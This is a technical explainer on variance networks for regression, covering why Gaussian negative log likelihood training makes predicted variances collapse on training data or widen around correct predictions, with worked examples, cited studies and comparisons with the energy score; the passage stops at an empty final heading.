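# Variance networks: why likelihood training gives unreliable predictive uncertainty outside the training data

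## What is a variance network, and what is its variance meant to say?

A variance network is a neural network for regression, the task of predicting a number from other numbers. For each input it outputs a mean, which is the prediction, and a variance, which indicates how far the true value may lie from that prediction. (Some papers say "mean-variance network", or use "variance network" only for the part that produces the variance.) Engineers use these networks where the error bar has to change from case to case, as in radio planning, depth estimation from images and models of how a robot moves. They usually train them with a loss function called the Gaussian negative log likelihood, or NLL. Because of the form of this loss, the variance can be too small on the training data and close to arbitrary where there were no data.

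### From one output to two

An ordinary regression network takes an input x and returns one number. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to minimize the average squared difference between predictions and observed targets. Bishop (1994) showed in *Mixture Density Networks* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output approaches the average target at each x, and the remaining squared error equals the average scatter of the targets around that curve. Ordinary regression therefore provides a kind of error bar, but it is the same for every input.

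A single error bar can be badly wrong when the noise varies with the input. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) uses a toy data set whose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The targets follow y = x·sin(x) + 0.3·ε₁ + 0.3·x·ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The total noise variance is 0.09·(1 + x²), so the standard deviation grows from 0.3 at x = 0 to about 3.0 at x = 10. A single error bar would be roughly 1.8, which is about six times too wide at x = 0 and about 40% too narrow at x = 10.

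A second output lets the error bar follow the noise. Suppose that the target at x has a Gaussian distribution, and let the network supply both its mean μ(x) and its variance σ²(x). The density is then

p(y | x) = 1/√(2πσ²(x)) · exp( −(y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) )

If the data points are independent, the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these densities, and maximum likelihood training looks for the weights that make the product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into one for a minimum. Each data point then contributes

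NLL = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ log 2π

The last term is a constant, about 0.92, and many papers drop it. The difference y − μ(x) is the residual.

As σ grows, the residual term shrinks and the logarithmic term rises, a trade-off described in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), which applies this loss to networks that stand in for particle-physics calculations. For a residual of 2, leaving out the constant, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The minimum is at 4, the square of the residual. The squared residual therefore serves as the target for the variance output, so the training data need not include correct variances. Nix and Weigend, who introduced the method in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), remark that maximising the likelihood "invents" this target.

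If σ² is the same for every x, the logarithm is a constant and dividing by 2σ² rescales the sum without moving its minimum, so only the squared error is left to minimise. Bishop shows that the best single value for σ² is the mean squared residual. Ordinary regression is therefore the special case of a variance network in which the variance cannot depend on the input.

### Building the second output

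Bishop's networks could combine several Gaussians, and a variance network is the case with just one. He computed all the outputs from one shared set of hidden units, the intermediate units between input and output. Nix and Weigend considered this too restrictive, because hidden units trained to predict the mean may not suit the variance. They gave the variance output its own hidden layer, which received both the input and the hidden units of the mean. They thought two entirely separate networks would be appropriate if the mean and the variance depended on the input in unrelated ways.

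In *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, Gast and Roth (2018) convert an existing network to predict both a mean and a variance by doubling the number of outputs in its last layer, while Detlefsen and colleagues use a separate network for each. Both designs use the same loss, but when the mean and variance share units, a weight change that improves the variance can also change the mean.

A variance must be positive, but a network's raw output can be any number. Nix and Weigend take the exponential of the raw output. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, have the network predict the logarithm of the variance, which is equivalent and avoids a possible division by zero. Another common choice is softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), where z is the raw output. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*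 (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses softplus and adds a minimum variance such as 10⁻⁶. For a raw output of −5, the exponential and softplus both give about 0.007, but for +5 the exponential gives 148 and softplus gives 5.0. Both functions can get arbitrarily close to zero during training, so only the added minimum keeps the variance above a fixed positive value.

### What the variance stands for

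Noise is heteroscedastic when its variance changes with the input, as it does in the toy data. Without the term 0.3·x·ε₂, the noise would be homoscedastic, with a standard deviation of 0.3 everywhere. In both cases the noise is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove. In the original data, a million further observations at x = 5 would still scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the curve itself, and near x = 5 it would still be large after three observations but almost gone after a million. Predictive uncertainty is the total uncertainty about a new target. If its aleatoric and epistemic parts are independent, their variances add, so noise with a standard deviation of 3 around a curve known to within a standard deviation of 4 gives a predictive standard deviation of 5.

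The data support is the region of input space from which the training data come, here the interval from 0 to 10. An input of x = 15 lies outside it and is one kind of out-of-distribution input. If the formula still holds there, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5, but no observation gives evidence about that number or about the height of the curve at that point.

Researchers disagree about which of these uncertainties the second output measures. Kendall and Gal treat it as aleatoric, as do Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. Kendall and Gal add that a single network fitted with this loss does not capture epistemic uncertainty, and that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. In Detlefsen and colleagues' set-up, the variance network alone has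 to represent the predictive uncertainty, including the epistemic part.

Nix and Weigend interpreted the learned variance as the sum of the noise and the misfit of the mean. This follows from the loss, because the NLL depends on the data only through residuals, and a residual of 2 has the same effect whether it comes from noise or a badly placed curve. They applied this to a record of laser intensity whose noise was known to be little more than rounding error. Since that noise was roughly uniform, any variation in the predicted variance had to reflect misfit, so they used it to identify where the network modelled the laser's behaviour poorly. But misfit is also different from epistemic uncertainty, since a flexible network can pass close to three isolated observations, leaving tiny residuals, while the true curve between them remains unknown.

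The laser record also illustrates calibration, the agreement between stated and observed frequencies. For a Gaussian, about 95% of targets should fall within two standard deviations of the mean. On the training data 94.9% did, but on some 24,000 further points only 88.0% did. Good calibration does not guarantee that the variance is right at each input, because the count pools all inputs. On the toy data, a constant interval of suitable width would contain 95% of the targets while being far too wide on the left and too narrow on the right.

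A proper scoring rule is harder to satisfy in this way. It scores the whole predicted distribution, and its expected value is best when the prediction is the true distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend the NLL as a training loss for this reason. If the mean is right and the targets at some input scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, then predicting a standard deviation of 1 gives an expected NLL of 0.50, leaving out the constant term. Predicting 2 gives 0.82 and predicting 0.5 gives 1.31, so halving the true value raises the loss more than doubling it does. But the guarantee applies to an expectation over new data from the data distribution. It doesn't apply to an average over the points the network has already fitted, or to inputs the distribution doesn't produce.

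Many applications report entropy instead of variance. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it equals ½ log(2πeσ²), or about 1.42 + log σ, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Doubling σ adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Across the toy data, the entropy of the noise rises from 0.2 to 2.5 nats. The formula doesn't include the mean, so two predictions with the same variance have the same entropy even if one mean is right and the other is badly wrong.

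### Where variance networks are in use

Seitzer and colleagues call NLL training the de facto standard for this kind of regression. It is used to produce error bars and to train deep ensembles, which combine several networks trained from different starting weights. In generative models, a decoder, the part that turns a compact code into an image, can output a mean and a variance for each pixel. Dynamics models predict the next state of a robot or a simulated world from its present state and an action, and a planning algorithm can then account for the spread of outcomes. In particle physics, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate surrogate amplitudes with calibrated uncertainties*, train networks to predict a calculated quantity and its uncertainty. They call the uncertainty learned through the likelihood loss "systematic" and separate it from the statistical uncertainty. *Local Conformal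 Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* points out that intervals built from the predicted σ depend on the Gaussian assumption. Skewed or heavy-tailed residuals would require another distribution.

### A case that works: radio path loss

Path loss is the drop in signal power between a transmitter and a receiver, measured in decibels (dB). Network planners add a margin for error when they predict it. Ethier (2025), in *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty*, trained small neural networks of about 4,500 weights to predict the mean and variance of path loss from three features: the frequency, the length of the link, and the total depth of obstructions along the straight line between the antennas. The data came from drive tests by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in six places: London, Merthyr Tydfil, Nottingham, Southampton, Stevenage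 and Boston in Lincolnshire. Ethier took 20,000 samples at each of six frequencies in each place, trained on five places and tested on the sixth, and repeated this ten times for each test place.

| Network | Root mean squared error (dB) | Targets inside the 95% intervals | Mean interval width (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, both outputs | 7.4 | 95.1% | 29.6 |
| Shared first layer, separate branches | 7.7 | 94.7% | 30.0 |
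| Two separate networks | 8.3 | 95.0% | 32.5 |
| Squared error, constant variance | 7.4 | 93.2% | 27.0 |

Full sharing did best here, contrary to what Nix and Weigend found on their own problems. Ethier suggests that producing both outputs keeps the network from overspecialising.

The constant-variance network's standard deviation of 6.9 dB came from validation data that Ethier split off from the five training places, but its errors in the unseen place were nearer 7.4 dB. If those errors were Gaussian, a 27.0 dB interval would contain about 93.2% of them, which matches the coverage Ethier observed, and a constant interval of 29.0 dB would contain about 95%. The coverage figures are therefore good evidence that the variance network got the overall width right in a town it had not seen, but much weaker evidence that it put the wide intervals on the right links. Its residuals divided by their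 predicted standard deviations were close to Gaussian, which counts somewhat in its favour, but Ethier gives no such figure for the constant variance.

The held-out towns in Ethier's variance experiment were new places, but their inputs were much like the training data, with the same six frequencies, the same three features and mostly the same sort of obstructed link. The 95.1% is therefore a result about the variance inside the data support, or very near it. Ethier and Châteauvert (2024), in *Machine Learning-Based Path Loss Modeling with Simplified Features*, held out whole cities on the same data because neighbouring measurements within one city are too alike for a fair test. Even so, 98.5% of the measurements had no line of sight to the transmitter. They say their models carried over easily from one city to the next because the clutter of buildings and trees was similar, with the newer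 buildings of Stevenage as the exception. Ethier, Châteauvert and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Feature Engineering and Statistical Validation for ML-Based Path Loss Prediction*, concede that some doubt remains because the measurements share a country and a measurement team. They also tested on more than 120,000 measurements from ten Canadian regions, where the error stayed near 7 dB, but those networks were trained with squared error and had no variance output.

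Ethier reports that the largest predicted variances fell on links with a clear line of sight, which are physically the easiest but were rare in the training set, and interprets them as a sign of the model's ignorance. But the training set did contain some of these links. If the predicted mean fitted them poorly, training would have produced a large variance from the large residuals alone, without any measure of how rare the links were. This is at least plausible, because Ethier and Châteauvert had listed as a limitation that their network predicted a loss from obstacles even at zero obstruction depth, though they attributed part of it to real physical effects. Ethier's map of interval widths is blank inside buildings, where there were no measurements, but Ethier marked that boundary by hand.

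Users need the predicted variance to match the actual spread of new targets around the predicted mean where there are training data, and to rise where there are none, because the mean there is a guess. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues accordingly want a network trained on one data set to give high uncertainty on a completely different one. The NLL is designed to match the variance to the spread, but nothing in it makes the variance rise away from the data. In Bishop's derivation, the density of the inputs, which describes where the data lie, is a separate term in the likelihood that does not depend on the weights, so it drops out before training begins.

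## Why does the predicted variance come out too small on the training data?

The variance output learns from the squared residuals on the training data, and fitting the mean makes those residuals smaller than the noise. A flexible enough mean can reduce them to zero. The loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the predicted variance approaches zero.

### The two gradients

Write s for the predicted variance at one data point and r for the residual y − μ. Without the constant, the loss at that point is ½ log s + r²/(2s). Its derivatives are

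∂NLL/∂μ = (μ − y) / s

∂NLL/∂s = (s − r²) / (2s²)

For a fixed residual r, the loss is smallest at s = r², as described in the previous section, where it equals ½ log r² + ½. This minimum is about −1.8 for r² = 0.01 and about −6.4 for r² = 0.000001. Each further tenfold reduction in r lowers it by about 2.3, so the loss has no lower bound as r approaches zero.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean makes the problem worse. In ordinary regression, this derivative shrinks as the mean approaches the target. Here it is divided by the predicted variance s, so if s stays equal to r², its size is 1/|r|, which is 10 at a residual of 0.1 and 1,000 at a residual of 0.001.

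Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, call the result variance overfitting. They point out that once r is zero, the derivative for s is positive at every s and grows as s shrinks, so the variance falls at an accelerating rate. In practice the output function slows this down. If the network outputs z = log s, the derivative with respect to z is ½(1 − r²/s), which stays at ½ when r is zero. Softplus behaves almost identically for small variances. Equal steps in z shrink the variance by equal factors, so it approaches zero but never reaches it. The final variance then depends on when training stopped and hardly at all on the noise.

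### One perfect fit is enough

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the mean has to match only one target exactly for the training loss to fall without limit, provided the network can change its outputs there with little effect on neighbouring points. As the predicted variance at that point shrinks to zero, its loss goes to minus infinity while the others stay finite, so the average loss also goes to minus infinity. Restricting the mean does not rule this out, since even a constant mean can equal one of the targets.

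This happens because the sample is finite. Suppose the targets at some input have variance V and the predicted mean is off by b. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) show in an appendix to *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* that the expected loss over new targets is ½ log s + (V + b²)/(2s), where s is the predicted variance. This loss is smallest at s = V + b², which is above zero. Training replaces the expectation with the loss on one observed target per input, so V no longer appears in the formula.

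A predicted variance that is too small raises the loss on new data. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the mean passes exactly through a training target, and the predicted variance is 0.01. The difference between that target and a new one at the same input has variance 2, because both contain noise. The expected loss on the new target is then about 98, compared with 0.5 for the true mean and variance.

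### The same shortfall in a linear fit

Even a linear model that doesn't fit the data perfectly can underestimate the noise variance. Suppose the model has the right form and p free parameters, and is fitted by least squares to n points whose noise has variance σ². The noise is a vector with n components, and the fit absorbs the part that lies in the p directions in which the parameters can change the predictions. The other n − p directions each contribute σ² on average, so the expected mean squared residual is (1 − p/n)σ². With 40 parameters and 100 points, this is 60% of the true noise variance.

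The fitted mean's expected squared error on new targets at the same inputs is larger than the noise variance, because the mean was partly fitted to the noise in the training targets. It equals (1 + p/n)σ², or 140% of the noise variance in this example. If the noise is Gaussian and all inputs influence the fit equally, a nominal 95% interval based on the training residuals would contain only about 80% of the new targets.

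Statisticians correct for this underestimate by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n, where n is the number of data points and p is the number of fitted parameters. The correction requires a known p smaller than n. A modern network often has more weights than data points, and the number of weights is a poor measure of how much noise the network can fit. Detlefsen and colleagues call degrees of freedom "a quite elusive quantity" in regression.

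### Why a variance needs more local data than a mean

A single observation at an input is enough to estimate the mean there, but not the variance. The usual sample variance divides by N − 1, which for one observation gives zero divided by zero. The maximum likelihood estimate divides by N instead, so for one observation it gives a variance of zero, which is the collapse described above. Detlefsen and colleagues describe the N − 1 formula as the maximum likelihood estimate, which is not strictly correct.

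If the mean is known, a single squared residual is an unbiased but poor estimate of the variance, with a standard deviation 1.41 times the variance itself. Squared Gaussian residuals are also skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, and 68% of them lie below the true variance. Detlefsen and colleagues give this skew as a reason to expect underestimation wherever few observations influence the variance. Even with a perfect mean, a variance output flexible enough to follow each squared residual would be too small at about two-thirds of the points, but its training loss would be about 0.64 per point lower than that of the true variance.

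Neighbouring observations help, because the predicted mean and variance both change continuously with the input. In the toy data from the previous section, a sample of 500 points has about ten within 0.1 of x = 5. The mean there is about −4.8, and those ten points estimate it with a standard error of roughly 0.5. Their sample variance, however, has a standard error of 47% of the true value. A data set can therefore be dense enough to estimate the mean but too sparse to estimate the variance, and ten close neighbours are rare when the input has many dimensions. When Detlefsen and colleagues fitted a model to 500 such points, the mean was almost perfect but the variance was clearly too small. Their response includes local mini-batches and a Student-t likelihood.

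### Decoders with an unbounded likelihood

The collapse can occur even more easily in a generative model. The decoder's codes are unobserved random draws from a simple distribution, so the likelihood of a data point averages over all possible codes. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, prove that this likelihood has no upper bound when the output is Gaussian with unconstrained covariance.

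The proof uses a decoder with one hidden unit. The decoder's mean is the same training example for every code, and its variance depends on which side of a plane through the origin the code lies. As one weight scale α grows, the variance tends to 1 on one side and falls like exp(−2α) on the other. Codes on the second side make the density at the chosen example grow without bound, while codes on the first side keep the density at every other example above a fixed positive level. The log-likelihood therefore goes to infinity.

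For an image of 28 × 28 pixels and α = 5, the small variance is about 0.00005, which raises the log density at the copied image by about 3,900 compared with a variance of 1. The resulting model is useless because its density has a single peak, at that image, and falls off equally in all directions. Mattei and Frellsen connect this to mode collapse, the tendency of some generative models to produce too little variety. Their construction shows that such solutions exist, and they think training without regularisation will probably move toward them. Models with binary outputs do not have this problem because the probability of a discrete outcome cannot exceed one.

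### What a minimum variance repairs

Mattei and Frellsen also prove that the likelihood is bounded again if the eigenvalues of the covariance, which are the variances along its principal directions, cannot fall below a floor ξ. The log-likelihood of n examples in p dimensions is then at most −np log √(2πξ). Adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance is enough to impose this floor.

For a variance network, a variance floor ξ likewise keeps the loss per point from falling below ½ log ξ, which is about −6.9 with the floor of 10⁻⁶ that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest. The floor also prevents division by zero, but it doesn't make the variance right. If the mean passes through every target, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the floor at every input. The floor would then be a correct error bar only if it equalled the noise variance, which is unknown. On the toy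 data, the noise variance runs from 0.09 to 9.09, so a floor that is right at x = 0 would be about a hundred times too small at x = 10.

### Separate penalties on the mean and the variance

A penalty on large weights discourages complicated functions, so it can act before the residuals vanish. In 2023 Wong-Toi and colleagues used one network for the mean, with weights θ, and another for the precision Λ = 1/σ², with weights φ. They added α‖θ‖² + β‖φ‖² to the loss, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared weights. To cover every combination of strengths on one finite map, they rewrote the total as

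ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) · [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²]

with ρ and γ between 0 and 1. Here ρ is the importance of the data relative to the penalties, and γ is the share of the penalty that falls on the mean. Dividing by ρ recovers α = γ(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − γ)(1 − ρ)/ρ. On the resulting square, which they call a phase diagram by analogy with physics, they distinguish five regimes.

| Penalties | Fitted mean | Predicted standard deviation |
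|---|---|---|
| Both dominate the data | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the precision | Flat | Adapts to the residuals |
| Moderate on the mean, very weak on the precision | Smooth, with large residuals | Matches each residual |
| Weak on the mean | Passes through nearly every target | Close to zero |
| Intermediate on both | Follows the main pattern | Follows the changing noise |

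In the fourth regime the residuals vanish over a wide range of γ, because a penalty on the precision hardly matters once the variance has no residuals left to fit. In the third regime the underestimation is of the other kind, and the variance is tiny wherever a target happens to lie close to the mean. Some boundaries between regimes are sharp, so when regularisation is weak, a small change in the penalties can turn a flat mean into one that passes through the data.

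### What the theory explains

To find out whether the regimes depend on the network's architecture, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the two networks with arbitrary smooth functions, and the weight penalties with the average squared slope of each function. They call this a field theory, after the branch of physics that treats whole functions as the unknowns. In one dimension with evenly spread inputs, the optimal functions satisfy

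μ − y = 2α σ² μ″

r² − σ² = 4β Λ″

where two primes denote the second derivative, a measure of curvature. Without a penalty on the mean (α = 0), the first equation forces every residual to zero. Without a penalty on the precision (β = 0), the second makes the variance equal the squared residual at every input. If both penalties are absent, the residual and the variance must both be zero, which no finite precision satisfies, so there is no solution.

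The second equation also limits what a precision penalty can do. The theory takes the slope of Λ to be zero at both ends of the domain, so Λ″ averages to zero across it. The average predicted variance therefore equals the average squared training residual for any β. Penalising the precision smooths the error bars, but it can't add back the noise that the mean has fitted. In the theory, only the penalty on the mean can keep the residuals from shrinking.

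In 2025 Wong-Toi and colleagues proved that the loss has no lower bound if either penalty is zero. Their proof sets the mean equal to the data everywhere and the precision to a constant C. The residuals are then zero, a constant has no slope to penalise, and the loss falls in proportion to log C. They conclude that a well-posed problem requires both penalties. But the same choice of mean and precision leaves the loss without a lower bound even when both penalties are present, because the slope of the mean adds only a fixed, finite amount to the loss, and raising C still lowers it indefinitely.

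Their proof that a minimum exists also assumes an upper limit on the precision. They present this as a technical convenience, and a limit as loose as 2¹⁰⁰ would do, but the proof fails without one. An upper limit on the precision is also a lower limit on the variance, so the theory needs Mattei and Frellsen's remedy as well as the penalties. Real networks with weight penalties can do without this limit. With a softplus output, a higher precision requires larger weights, and the squares of those weights grow faster than the logarithm of the precision. The loss therefore stays bounded, as long as the penalty also covers the constant term in the output layer.

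The paper's inference that smoothing is stronger where data are sparse, in inverse proportion to the density of the inputs, is also doubtful. In the formula, the density multiplies both the likelihood and the penalties, so it cancels in any region where it is constant. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect especially cautious predictions where data are sparse.

### How the penalties performed

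In the 2025 paper, Wong-Toi and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on most data sets. They trained the mean network alone at first, then both networks together, with six runs at each setting in a grid of penalties. The data were simulated sets of 64 points, four standard regression sets (Concrete, Housing, Power and Yacht), and about ten million points from a climate simulation, with solar flux as the target. The regimes appeared in the same order on every data set, and numerical solutions of the field theory had a similar layout, which is good evidence that the regimes are general. But the boundaries between regimes differed across data sets, and at some settings, networks that differed only in their starting weights ended up in different regimes.

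Searching the whole square takes a lot of computation, so the paper recommends searching only the diagonal ρ = 1 − γ, which should always cross the useful regime. On that line, β is 1 − ρ and α is (1 − ρ)²/ρ. At ρ = 0.9, β is 0.1 and α is about 0.011. Wong-Toi and colleagues found the point on the diagonal with the lowest error in the mean and the point with the lowest error in the standard deviation (SD), then used the setting midway between them. They defined the SD error as the mean squared difference between the predicted SD and the absolute residual.

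They compared the result with β-NLL, a reweighted loss from Seitzer and colleagues, and with ensembles of six networks trained with plain likelihood. Lower is better in every column below, and all figures are from test data.

| Data set | Mean error, diagonal search | SD error, diagonal search | Calibration error, diagonal search | Calibration error, β-NLL | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
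| Sine (simulated) | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.231 |
| Concrete | 0.106 | 0.303 | 0.247 | 0.255 | 0.066 |
| Housing | 1.224 | 0.761 | 0.065 | 0.263 | 0.133 |
| Power | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.223 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| Yacht | 0.0077 | 0.0076 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.046 |
| Solar flux | 0.289 | 0.118 | 0.150 | 0.301 | 0.192 |

These figures do not support the paper's claim of robust calibration. On Sine the mean error and the SD error are identical. A predicted SD of zero would produce this, because the gap between zero and the absolute residual is the absolute residual. The calibration error of 0.250 also fits an SD of zero, since all the predicted quantiles would then equal the mean. If half the targets fall below the mean, the stated and observed frequencies differ by 0.25 on average. The mean and SD errors are also nearly equal on Power and Yacht, so the search probably selected collapsed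 variances on all three datasets.

The selection rule is a likely reason. According to the paper's appendix, the two errors used for selection were computed on the training data, where a model scores perfectly on both if its mean passes through every target and its SD is zero. Held-out data would fix this, but the SD error would still favor an SD that is too small. For Gaussian residuals, the average absolute residual is only 0.80 standard deviations, so the constant SD with the lowest SD error is 20% too small.

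The housing data showed the opposite problem. The method had the lowest calibration error of the three, but its mean error was 1.22 on targets scaled to a variance of 1, which is worse than one would expect from predicting the average every time. The clearest success was on solar flux, where the method had the best result on all three measures. But the training points there outnumber the weights by about thirty to one, so the predicted mean could not have passed through them all, and the experiment provides little evidence about collapse.

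The comparison with other methods is also unstable. The plain ensembles had the lowest calibration error on Concrete, Power and Yacht, but their mean errors on Concrete and Yacht were 2.2 and 6.3, far worse than a constant prediction. In the 2023 paper, Wong-Toi and colleagues reported mean errors for β-NLL of about 850 on Housing and 340 on Yacht. The 2025 paper reports 0.32 and 0.01 for the same method, so most of the earlier advantage over β-NLL on those datasets must have come from how that baseline was trained.

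### What remains to tune

The user has to choose one number for a floor, in the units of the target, or two strengths for penalties (one on the diagonal). The penalty strengths have to be chosen again for each data set, using held-out data. The 2025 experiments took roughly 500 GPU hours, although most of the networks were small.

Jordahn and colleagues object that such a search is often infeasible for large models. They also question whether the mean should be penalised to improve the variance estimate. Research on "double descent" has found that the test error of very large networks can continue to fall after they fit every training point, so a penalty strong enough to keep the training residuals representative of errors on new data could make the predictions worse. They propose fitting the mean without this penalty and fitting the variance on held-out data.

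## Why can the same loss give high entropy even where the mean is right?

A variance network can also put wide error bars around correct predictions. This tends to happen when most training residuals are small, a few are large, and the network has not learned which inputs produce the large ones. The NLL penalizes a narrow error bar around a wrong prediction far more than an unnecessarily wide one around a right prediction, so training widens all the error bars. *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (Harakeh and Waslander, 2021) showed this in networks that locate objects in images and proposed training with the energy score, which has the opposite asymmetry.

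### What a wrong width costs

Let the predicted standard deviation be k times the size of the residual. The NLL then exceeds its lowest possible value by

log k + 1/(2k²) − ½

The same formula gives the expected excess loss over new targets when the mean is right and the predicted standard deviation is k times that of the noise. The excess is about 1.8 at k = 10 and about 47 at k = 0.1. At k = 100 and k = 0.01, it is about 4.1 and about 5,000. An error bar ten times too wide adds little to the loss because the logarithm grows slowly, while one ten times too narrow multiplies the squared-residual term by 100.

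The minimum stays at k = 1 despite the asymmetry, because the NLL is a proper scoring rule. Harakeh and Waslander note that minimising any proper scoring rule should recover the true parameters in the limit of unlimited data. When a network cannot get every variance right, the shape of the loss away from its minimum affects which errors remain after training.

Harakeh and Waslander cite Machete's *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) for the claim that log likelihood favours the less informative of two forecasts. Machete compared forecasts whose densities miss the truth by equal amounts in opposite directions, not forecasts that double or halve the true standard deviation. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) make the second comparison in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*. They prove that log likelihood scores the wider forecast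 better for normal distributions and several others, but the narrower one better for the inverse gamma distribution. The asymmetry therefore depends on the assumed distribution as well as on the logarithm.

### Why a shared width comes out large

Suppose 90% of a network's residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and 10% have a standard deviation of 10, and the network has to give them all the same variance. The NLL is lowest when that variance equals the mean squared residual, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The predicted standard deviation is then 3.3, so nine predictions in ten have error bars more than three times too wide, and their entropy is 1.2 nats too high.

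The expected loss, without its constant, is 1.69 for this shared width and 5.45 for a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. A network that could separate the two groups would reach 0.73, so learning which predictions are bad would still lower the NLL. But this requires enough capacity and enough examples of large errors, and until the network has learned it, the wide variance gives the lowest loss available.

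The variance of 10.9 is correct as an average, but the pooled residuals are not Gaussian. If each group is Gaussian, the network's 95% intervals contain 95% of the targets, but its 50% intervals contain 89%. Checking only the 95% intervals would miss the problem.

Noisy gradients can make the variance jump upward. The derivative of the NLL with respect to the predicted standard deviation σ is (1 − z²)/σ, where z is the residual divided by σ. A perfect prediction contributes 1/σ, which pushes σ down. A residual of ten standard deviations contributes −99/σ, which pushes σ up enough to cancel the effect of 99 perfect predictions in the same batch.

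Imprecision in the variance output also favours wide predictions, even without outliers. Suppose the network can set log σ only with a random Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.5, so a typical width is off by a factor of about 1.65. The expected NLL is then lowest when log σ is centred 0.25 above its correct value, which makes the typical error bar 28% too wide.

### One variance for all of DETR's boxes

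An object detector draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object it finds and assigns the object to a category. Harakeh and Waslander describe a box by four numbers, the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners. To measure how well a predicted box fits the true one, they divide the area of overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. This ratio, intersection over union (IOU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

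They began with a toy test on DETR, a detector that outputs boxes without variances. They gave every box the same mock Gaussian, with one variance for all four coordinates, and varied it from 0.01 to 100,000. They computed the NLL separately for good boxes, with an IOU above 0.5, and for bad ones. The variance that minimized the NLL was about a hundred times smaller for the good boxes than for the bad ones. In both groups, the NLL rose much more steeply below that variance than above it, as expected from the formula.

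### The energy score

For a predicted distribution P and an observed target y, the energy score is

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, E is the average over those draws, and ‖·‖ is distance. The first term is the average distance to the target. The second gives credit for spread, without which a single point would always score best. Lower is better, and the score is strictly proper. It is also non-local, which means that probability near the target improves the score, while the NLL depends only on the density exactly at the target. (The "energy score" in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) is an unrelated quantity computed from the outputs of a classifier.)

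For a single number, the energy score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. With a Gaussian prediction it has a closed form, which Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, use as a training loss:

CRPS = σ · [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],  z = (y − μ)/σ

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For a residual of size r, the score is 2.38r at k = 10 and 0.94r at k = 0.1. Its minimum is 0.595r, at k = 1.2, so the score for the wide error bar (k = 10) exceeds the minimum by about five times as much as the score for the narrow one (k = 0.1).

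A very narrow prediction is almost a point at the predicted mean, a distance r from the target, so the score can't rise above r however small σ becomes. For a very wide prediction, both terms of the score grow in proportion to σ, and their difference approaches 0.23σ, which has no upper limit.

Buchweitz and colleagues' proof implies that, averaged over new targets around a correct mean, a standard deviation k times too large gives exactly k times as much excess CRPS as one k times too small.

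| Predicted SD divided by true SD | Expected excess NLL | Expected excess CRPS, in units of the true SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

In the example with 10% large residuals, the shared standard deviation that minimises the expected CRPS is 1.2, compared with 3.3 under the NLL. The 50% intervals then contain 54% of the targets and the 95% intervals contain 90%, so calibration is better overall but worse at the 95% level. The error bars fit the good predictions better and the bad ones worse, being eight times too narrow for the bad predictions instead of three times. Random error in log σ also has the opposite effect under the CRPS, making the best typical error bar about 17% too narrow.

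The energy score does not prevent the variance from collapsing when the mean passes through every training target. With a residual of zero, the CRPS is 0.23σ, which is smallest when σ is zero. The loss stays bounded, unlike the NLL, but minimizing it leads to the same wrong variance of zero.

The CRPS also has the units of the target, so a given relative error in σ raises it more where the noise is larger. On the toy data from the first section, doubling the predicted standard deviation would raise the CRPS ten times as much at x = 10 as at x = 0. The NLL weights both errors equally, which is an advantage if the low-noise region matters.

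### Three detectors and three losses

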